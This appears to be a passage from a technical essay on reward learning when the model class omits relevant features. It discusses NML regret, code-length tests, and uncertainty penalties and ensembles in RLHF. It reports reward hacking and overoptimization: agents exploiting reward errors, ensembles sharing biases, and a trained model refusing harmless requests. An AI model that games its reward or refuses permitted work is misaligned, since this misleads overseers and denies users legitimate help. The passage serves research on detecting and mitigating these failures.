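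They tested the complete method in a user study with twelve participants and four tasks, and compared it with a robot that treated every correction as fully explained by its features. In the two tasks where the robot lacked the relevant feature, the new method brought its path significantly closer to the desired one in terms of the measured features. In the other two tasks, the methods did not differ significantly. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method, but their ratings of whether the robot completed and understood the task did not differ significantly. The method reduced the damage from interpreting a correction through the wrong features, but it did not teach the robot the missing feature.

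Some reward learners make the opposite assumption. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) assumes that the class contains the person's reward and attributes answers that contradict it to mistakes, misjudgements or deliberate attacks. Such a learner would have to treat many consistent choices as errors in the case of the traveller with one probability for all days.

### Telling a noisy person from a wrong class

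A noisy person or a wrong class can produce a low β and a long code, so neither is enough to show that the class is wrong. Bobu and colleagues encountered this ambiguity when they asked people to keep a cup close to the table. The robot had the right feature, but its cost function was lowest if the cup went straight down and then stayed just above the table. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration looked noisy, and the robot clearly identified the right weights only after combining all twelve demonstrations.

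The robot also made the reverse error. From a different starting position, some people who kept the cup away from their bodies also happened to keep it away from the laptop, so the robot concluded with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. Bobu and colleagues add that their method cannot tell a missing feature from a wrong choice model, and that a more flexible class makes misspecification harder to detect because some hypothesis can explain almost any single input.

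Repeating the same comparison can separate noise from misfit, as it does with squared loss, and code lengths measure how strong the evidence is. In the earlier example of two journeys that differ only in changes, a class without a feature for changes gives each journey a probability of 1/2, so 20 answers take 20 bits. A rival class can give this pair its own free probability.

| Answers in favour of the direct train | Code length under the original class (bits) | Code length under the rival (bits) | Saving (bits) |
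|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 20 | 22.7 | −2.7 |
| 19 of 20 | 20 | 8.4 | 11.6 |

In the first case, the traveller's answers look like coin flips. In the second, the probability of a saving this large would be at most about one in 3,000 if the original class were right. Smaller errors take far more answers to detect. If the true probability were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the average saving would reach 10 bits only after about 500 repetitions.

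This works when the answers are independent and the person's choice probabilities are stable. A traveller who remembers the first answer might repeat it to be consistent. Twenty identical answers would then save about 17 bits, even if the first was a 50/50 choice. The test would correctly reject the class, which assumes independent choices, but a developer who inferred a strong preference for that journey would be mistaken. Unstable choice probabilities cause the opposite error. If the repeated questions fall on both workdays and weekends, a preference that depends on the day looks like noise. Asking several people the same question causes a similar problem, because their answers combine each person's noise with real differences between them.

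### What the rival and the record must contain

A test based on code lengths can find a misfit only if the rival class contains a distribution that fits the data better. Suppose the developer had divided the traveller's choices by the colour of the train instead of the kind of day, and the traveller had picked A half the time for each colour. The new class's code length would have been 106.5 bits, which is longer than that of the class with one probability. The developer would have learned only that colour was not the explanation.

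The missing factor also has to vary in the record. If all 100 choices had been on workdays, a single probability of 0.9 would have fitted them, and no rival model could have revealed the weekend preference. Likewise, if the person with circular preferences never compares A with C, the Bradley-Terry model fits the other two pairs exactly. Separate probabilities for those pairs fit no better and give a longer code because of their normalizers.

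A learner can ask for such variation once it has identified which feature needs it. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot used a person's demonstrations to find features that the person had taught poorly.

The robot then asked the person to choose between movements that differed in those features. In simulation, this approach beat a standard method of choosing questions by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few. But the robot starts from a fixed list of candidate features, so it doesn't choose questions to test for a factor missing from the list.

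Some errors in a model class do not allow a rival class to achieve a shorter code. For the traveller who chooses trains carefully and hotel rooms haphazardly, the Bradley-Terry model gives the exact probability of every choice between two trains or between two rooms, but it is wrong about whether the traveller prefers a better train or a better room. No other code for the train-only and room-only choices is shorter on average, however many of them the developer collects. A rival class could achieve a shorter code only if some questions asked the traveller to choose between a better train and a better room.

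## What an agent may safely do with the confidence score

An agent has to act on the reward it has learned, even though its developer can't rule out every error in the hypothesis class. It can use log K to penalize options with high regret, to decide when to ask the person, or to choose options to explore. High regret is a reason to try an option when exploring, but a reason for caution in the other two uses. Researchers have used NML both to guide exploration and to signal caution.

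### The same rule for boldness and for caution

MURAL, a robot-learning method by Li and colleagues, encourages an agent to explore unfamiliar states because its reward starts at 1/2 for a new state and falls with each unsuccessful visit.

*Offline Model-Based Optimization via Normalized Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Fu and Levine, 2021) presents NEMO, a method that uses pNML for caution. It addresses design problems with a fixed set of past designs, each with a measured score, and no chance to measure new ones. Fitting a model to the scores and searching for the design with the highest prediction tends to produce a design that the model overrates, because the data do not correct the model's predictions far from past designs.

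1. Divide the range of scores into 20 or 40 bins, and train one copy of the model for each bin.
2. Add the current candidate design to the training data, labelled with a different bin for each copy, and train each copy a little further.
3. Take the probability that each copy gives to its own bin, and divide by the sum of these probabilities. This approximates the pNML forecast of the candidate's score.
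4. Change the candidate slightly to raise its expected score under this forecast, and go back to the second step.

(The version they tested instead raised a plain average of the copies' internal predictions, which was easier to optimize.)

If a candidate design is unlike any past design, each copy of the model can fit the score bin it was assigned. The forecast then spreads over all the bins, and the expected score moves to the middle of the range. NEMO starts its search from the best past designs, so a middling score steers the search away from the candidate. In MURAL, most familiar states have rewards near zero, so a middling reward draws the agent toward unfamiliar states. pNML therefore makes an agent cautious if its familiar options score above the middle of the range and bold if they score below it.

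Fu and Levine proved that pNML's expected score differs from that of the genie, the model refitted with the true answer, by at most

2 · (highest possible score) · √(log K / 2),

with log K in nats. For scores between 0 and 1 and a regret of 0.01, the limit is 0.14. They add that this controls the distance to the true function if the model class contains it. Even then, the genie is a model fitted to limited data and may be inaccurate. If the class omits the true function, pNML and the genie can agree closely while both are far from the truth, as they were for the traveller whose choices depended on the day of the week.

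Fu and Levine tested NEMO on six tasks, including the design of superconductors, proteins and simulated robots. Each method proposed 128 designs. NEMO's best design beat every other method's best in three tasks. For superconductors it scored 127, compared with 90 for the next method and 74 for the best design in the data. NEMO's median design led in only one task. Fu and Levine claim a large lead for superconductors on both the best and the median design, but in their own results a standard Bayesian method had a higher median, 72.4 to NEMO's 66.4. For materials and molecules, a separately trained model replaced laboratory measurements.

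These tasks did not involve human choices, and MURAL learned from examples of success, so neither set of experiments tested NML confidence with a deliberately wrong model of a person.

If a classifier lacks a relevant feature, exploration can miss important differences between states and become risky. The classifier for the jointed robot hand used only the object's position, so it could not distinguish a gentle grip from a crushing one if both left the object in the same place. After many gentle grips, the robot would have no reason to seek out a crushing grip as something new, or to avoid it. For an unfamiliar state, a reward of 1/2 means that the classifier can fit either label, not that the state is safe to enter. In one maze, MURAL visited about 70% of the possible states. Exploring that widely is harmless in a simulation, but a household robot that did the same could cause damage.

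### Subtracting the regret from the reward

For a cautious agent, the simplest rule is to maximize

learned reward − λ × regret,

where the developer chooses the penalty weight λ. pNML assigns a regret to a comparison and not to a single option, so suppose that the agent compares each option with staying at home, which has a reward of zero.

Journey B involves a change of station across town, which would lower the traveller's reward by 3 units. The hypothesis class has no feature for station changes like this.

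| | Journey A | Journey B |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Regret (nats) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Penalized reward with λ = 5 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| Unmodelled harm | 0 | 3 |
| True value | 1.0 | −1.8 |

The agent picks B, but the traveller would have been better off staying at home. Increasing λ does not help the agent choose between the journeys, because it lowers both rewards equally.

A penalty based on the standard error of the reward would not prevent the mistake either. In the earlier expansion for logistic regression, xᵀH⁻¹x is the estimated variance of the reward difference, so

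log K ≈ p(1−p) × (standard error)².

The standard errors for A and B are therefore about 0.23 and 0.24. The harm is nearly 13 standard errors, so no ordinary confidence interval would include the true value of B.

This relation also shows that regret is a poor penalty even when the model is right. For the traveller whose past choices all involved a price difference of 10 euros, the regret was 0.0099 nats for another such pair but only 0.005 nats for a difference of 100 euros, although the standard error of the estimated reward gap rose from 0.22 to 2.2. The penalty is smaller for the less precise estimate because the predicted choice is almost certain. An agent that searches for extreme rewards will often meet such cases.

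Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, bring several kinds of penalty together in one formula. Given a distribution over the possible rewards *r* of an answer, the pessimistic reward is

−β log E[e^(−r/β)].

When β is very large, the formula gives the average reward, and as β approaches zero it gives the lowest reward in the distribution. In between, it gives roughly the average minus variance/(2β). But if every reward in the distribution is 1.2, the formula gives 1.2 for any β, even if the true value is −1.8. With the standard errors above, a β small enough to subtract 3 from journey B would also subtract about 2.7 from journey A. Both would then rank below staying at home, so the agent would never book anything.

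### An agent that selects its own test cases

pNML's guarantee limits the average excess loss over comparisons like those in the record. An agent that picks the option with the highest learned reward does not encounter an average sample of options.

In best-of-*n* sampling, a common way to use a reward model, a language model writes *n* answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest learned reward. An answer is at most *n* times as likely to be returned as to be drawn in a single attempt. If a measure of error is never negative and averages ε over ordinary answers, its average over the returned answers can therefore be as high as *n*ε.

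Suppose one answer in 10,000 carries an unmodelled harm of 3 and also has a higher learned reward than any harmless answer. A random answer has an expected harm of 0.0003. With 12,500 draws, there is a 71% chance that at least one is harmful, and the system returns a harmful answer whenever it draws one. The expected harm rises to 2.1, about 7,000 times as much. If the harmful answers have ordinary values for the model's features, their regret is no higher than that of other answers.

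Reinforcement learning similarly trains the language model to produce answers with high learned rewards. Developers usually add a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. This KL penalty limits how far the answers can move from familiar ones, but does not correct errors in the reward.

### Ensembles that share their errors

The experiments with language models don't use NML to measure uncertainty. Most use the disagreement within an ensemble. Their results are still relevant because neither NML nor ensemble disagreement reveals an error that all the models share.

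Coste, Anwar and colleagues reported the most encouraging early results in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and tried three ways to combine the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. In place of a human, a reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the training data and judged the final answers. The learned reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

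With best-of-*n* sampling and up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles improved the final score by about 30% over single reward models, and by about 75% when 25% of the training labels were reversed. Using the ensemble's lowest score, or its average minus the variance, prevented any decline as *n* grew. The average alone did not prevent it when labels were reversed. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced the decline but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced its final performance.

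The reversed labels make the Bradley-Terry choice model wrong, because the better answer in effect wins 75% of the time, however much better it is. But random reversals don't favour any kind of answer, so they leave the order of preference intact. A systematic error, such as a preference for confident but false answers, would bias all five models in the same direction. Coste and colleagues explain that taking the lowest score is safe only if at least one model doesn't overestimate the reward.

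*Helping or Herding?* tested this condition with real human preferences. The researchers pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times for each task. This produced 25 reward models per size and task, which were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. The middle-sized models, for example, agreed with people on an average of 69.3% of summary comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining tended to overrate the same answers, so ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately.

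Even these ensembles shared errors. Reinforcement learning produced summaries that were too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for quality. Assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic layouts. In one example, every model in an ensemble gave a high score to a wordy reply that did not answer the question. The experiments don't establish how much of this came from the model class, since the models could all have learned the same bias from the annotators' habits. In either case, subtracting the disagreement could not have removed the error.

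Scores across an ensemble also may not be comparable, because Bradley-Terry determines rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. The lowest of five scores may belong to the model with the lowest constant. To prevent this, the researchers penalized reward models when the two scores in a pair did not sum to about zero.

### Reward models that estimate their own uncertainty

Recent methods build the uncertainty estimate into the reward model. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave each answer a normal distribution over rewards, with a learned mean and standard deviation. They measured an answer's uncertainty by how much its distribution overlaps with those of other answers, and subtracted 10 times this uncertainty from the mean reward. They trained a small language model on the penalized reward, and another language model compared the trained model's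 answers with those of GPT-4o.

| Reward used in training | Step with the highest win rate | Highest win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single Bradley-Terry model | 640 | 49.1 |
| Ensemble, average | 896 | 47.0 |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 896 | 50.3 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 896 | 47.8 |
| Reward distribution with overlap penalty | 960 | 54.7 |

The new method postponed the decline and reached a higher peak. The model trained on the Bradley-Terry reward had started refusing harmless requests that the model trained with the new method answered normally. The result depended on the penalty weight. With no penalty, the method did about as well as Bradley-Terry. With a weight of 50, the language model failed to learn a stable policy.

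Sun and colleagues found that their uncertainty estimate was higher for mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than for ordinary chat, while the ensemble's disagreement was about the same for all of them. When they reversed a growing share of the training labels, uncertainty rose until half were reversed and then fell again, because the reversed preferences had become the consistent pattern. With every label reversed, the model would be confident in the opposite of what people want. The same is true of pNML, because reversing every recorded choice reverses the sign of all the Bradley-Terry weights but leaves K unchanged for every comparison.

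Like regret, the overlap penalty tends to be smaller for an answer with an unusually high reward, even if the high reward is a mistake. For example, if two answers' rewards each have a standard deviation of 1, the overlap is 1 when their means are equal but 0.14 when their means differ by 4.

Liu and colleagues tested a penalty based on confidence intervals. They selected the answer with the highest lower limit for its reward from up to 128 answers to each of 805 prompts, and used a separate reward model as the judge. The penalty improved the score in 17 of 20 comparisons, which covered four selection rules and five numbers of answers, but the gains were small. With the basic rule and 40 answers per prompt, the score was 299.8 with the penalty and 294.7 without it. With 128 answers, the scores fell to 249.7 and 244.3, so the penalty did not prevent the decline. The intervals also assume that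 the reward and choice models are correct.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) gives less weight to rewards when either the reward model or the human annotations are uncertain. It reports 93.6% fewer reward hacking incidents in small grid worlds, and almost no safety violations with up to 30% annotation noise. This is good evidence of robustness to noise, but noisy annotations are a different problem from a feature missing from every hypothesis.

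*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing such methods, describes epistemic uncertainty as "arising from limited preference data". This narrow sense of the term excludes the approximation gap, so a method can do well by this standard and still report high confidence about journey B.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses conformal prediction, which sets the width of its intervals from a model's errors on held-out data, and reports less reward hacking on three preference datasets. Conformal intervals have an advantage under misspecification because a wrong model makes larger errors on held-out data and so gets wider intervals. But their standard guarantee, like pNML's, requires new cases to be exchangeable with the held-out ones. Reinforcement learning changes which answers the language model produces, so the guarantee may fail during training.

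### Questions that the agent never asks

Suppose an agent asks the traveller about a comparison whenever its regret is above 0.05 nats, and otherwise acts on its forecast.

When the traveller's choices depend on the day but the model uses a single probability for all days, the regret falls below 0.05 after 19 answers. The agent then stops asking, even though its forecast of 1/2 is wrong by 0.4 every day. Low regret also keeps it from asking about the two journeys that differ only in changes (zero) or whether the traveller would prefer a better train or a better room (about 0.002 nats).

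A lower threshold would produce more questions, but mostly about comparisons where the class already allows different answers.

The rule can also make the agent ask too many questions. For the buyer who would accept at most one flat, the regret stays at one bit, so the agent would ask about every new flat. This would be a nuisance rather than a danger, but a person asked too many pointless questions may start to answer carelessly.

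### Rules that allow for a wrong class

A high regret is still a good reason to defer to the person, because it shows that the data and the class together do not settle the answer. To act on a low regret, the agent also needs evidence from another source that the class is adequate for the kind of decision it faces.

The agent can use random audits to look for harmful options, setting aside a share of its questions for options it is about to choose, whatever their regret. If 5% of those options would cause serious harm, 60 random audits have a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 1% would, the same chance takes about 300 audits. The audits must sample the options that the agent would actually choose, since a random sample from the old record would rarely include the ones it overrates. Retraining the agent changes its choices, so the audits have to start again. Audits also find only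 the harms that the person can recognize, so a traveller who doesn't know about the change of station will approve journey B.

Adversarial questions need fewer answers, but the developer has to guess where the reward might be wrong. The developer could ask about options that the current reward ranks highly and that a reward model with different features ranks poorly. Suppose two such options are journeys A and B, and the learned rewards give a probability of 0.55 that the traveller will choose B. If the traveller knows about the change of station and follows Bradley-Terry with the true values, the probability is 0.06. Each answer then provides about 0.8 bits of evidence against the forecast on average, so about a dozen answers provide 10 bits. A developer who has to learn the true probability from the answers would need a few more.

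The agent can also subtract an allowance for misspecification. Unlike the regret, this allowance should not shrink as more comparisons of the old kind arrive. Subtracting the same amount from every journey wouldn't help the agent choose between A and B, so the allowance should depend on which kinds of option have passed an audit. Suppose the developer assumes that no unmodelled harm exceeds 3 units. If 60 audits of journeys like A find no harm, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of them are harmful. The expected harm is then at most 0.05 × 3 = 0.15. Journeys with a change of station, like B, have not been audited, so their allowance is the full 3 units. A then scores 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80 and B scores 1.15 − 3 = −1.85, so the agent picks A. This result depends on the assumed maximum harm, which cannot be learned from any record of choices, and on someone recognizing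 that B is a different kind of journey.

When an audit or a code-length test reveals an error, the developer can widen the class, which also makes the regret more useful. Suppose the developer adds a feature for changes of station, but no past comparison involved one. The regret for comparing B with staying at home then rises to its maximum of 0.693 nats, as it did with the added feature for changes of train. At the original weight of 5, the penalty lowers B's learned reward from 1.2 to −2.3, and the agent chooses A. The regret is also far above the threshold of 0.05, so an agent that asks when uncertain would ask the traveller about the change of station before booking B.
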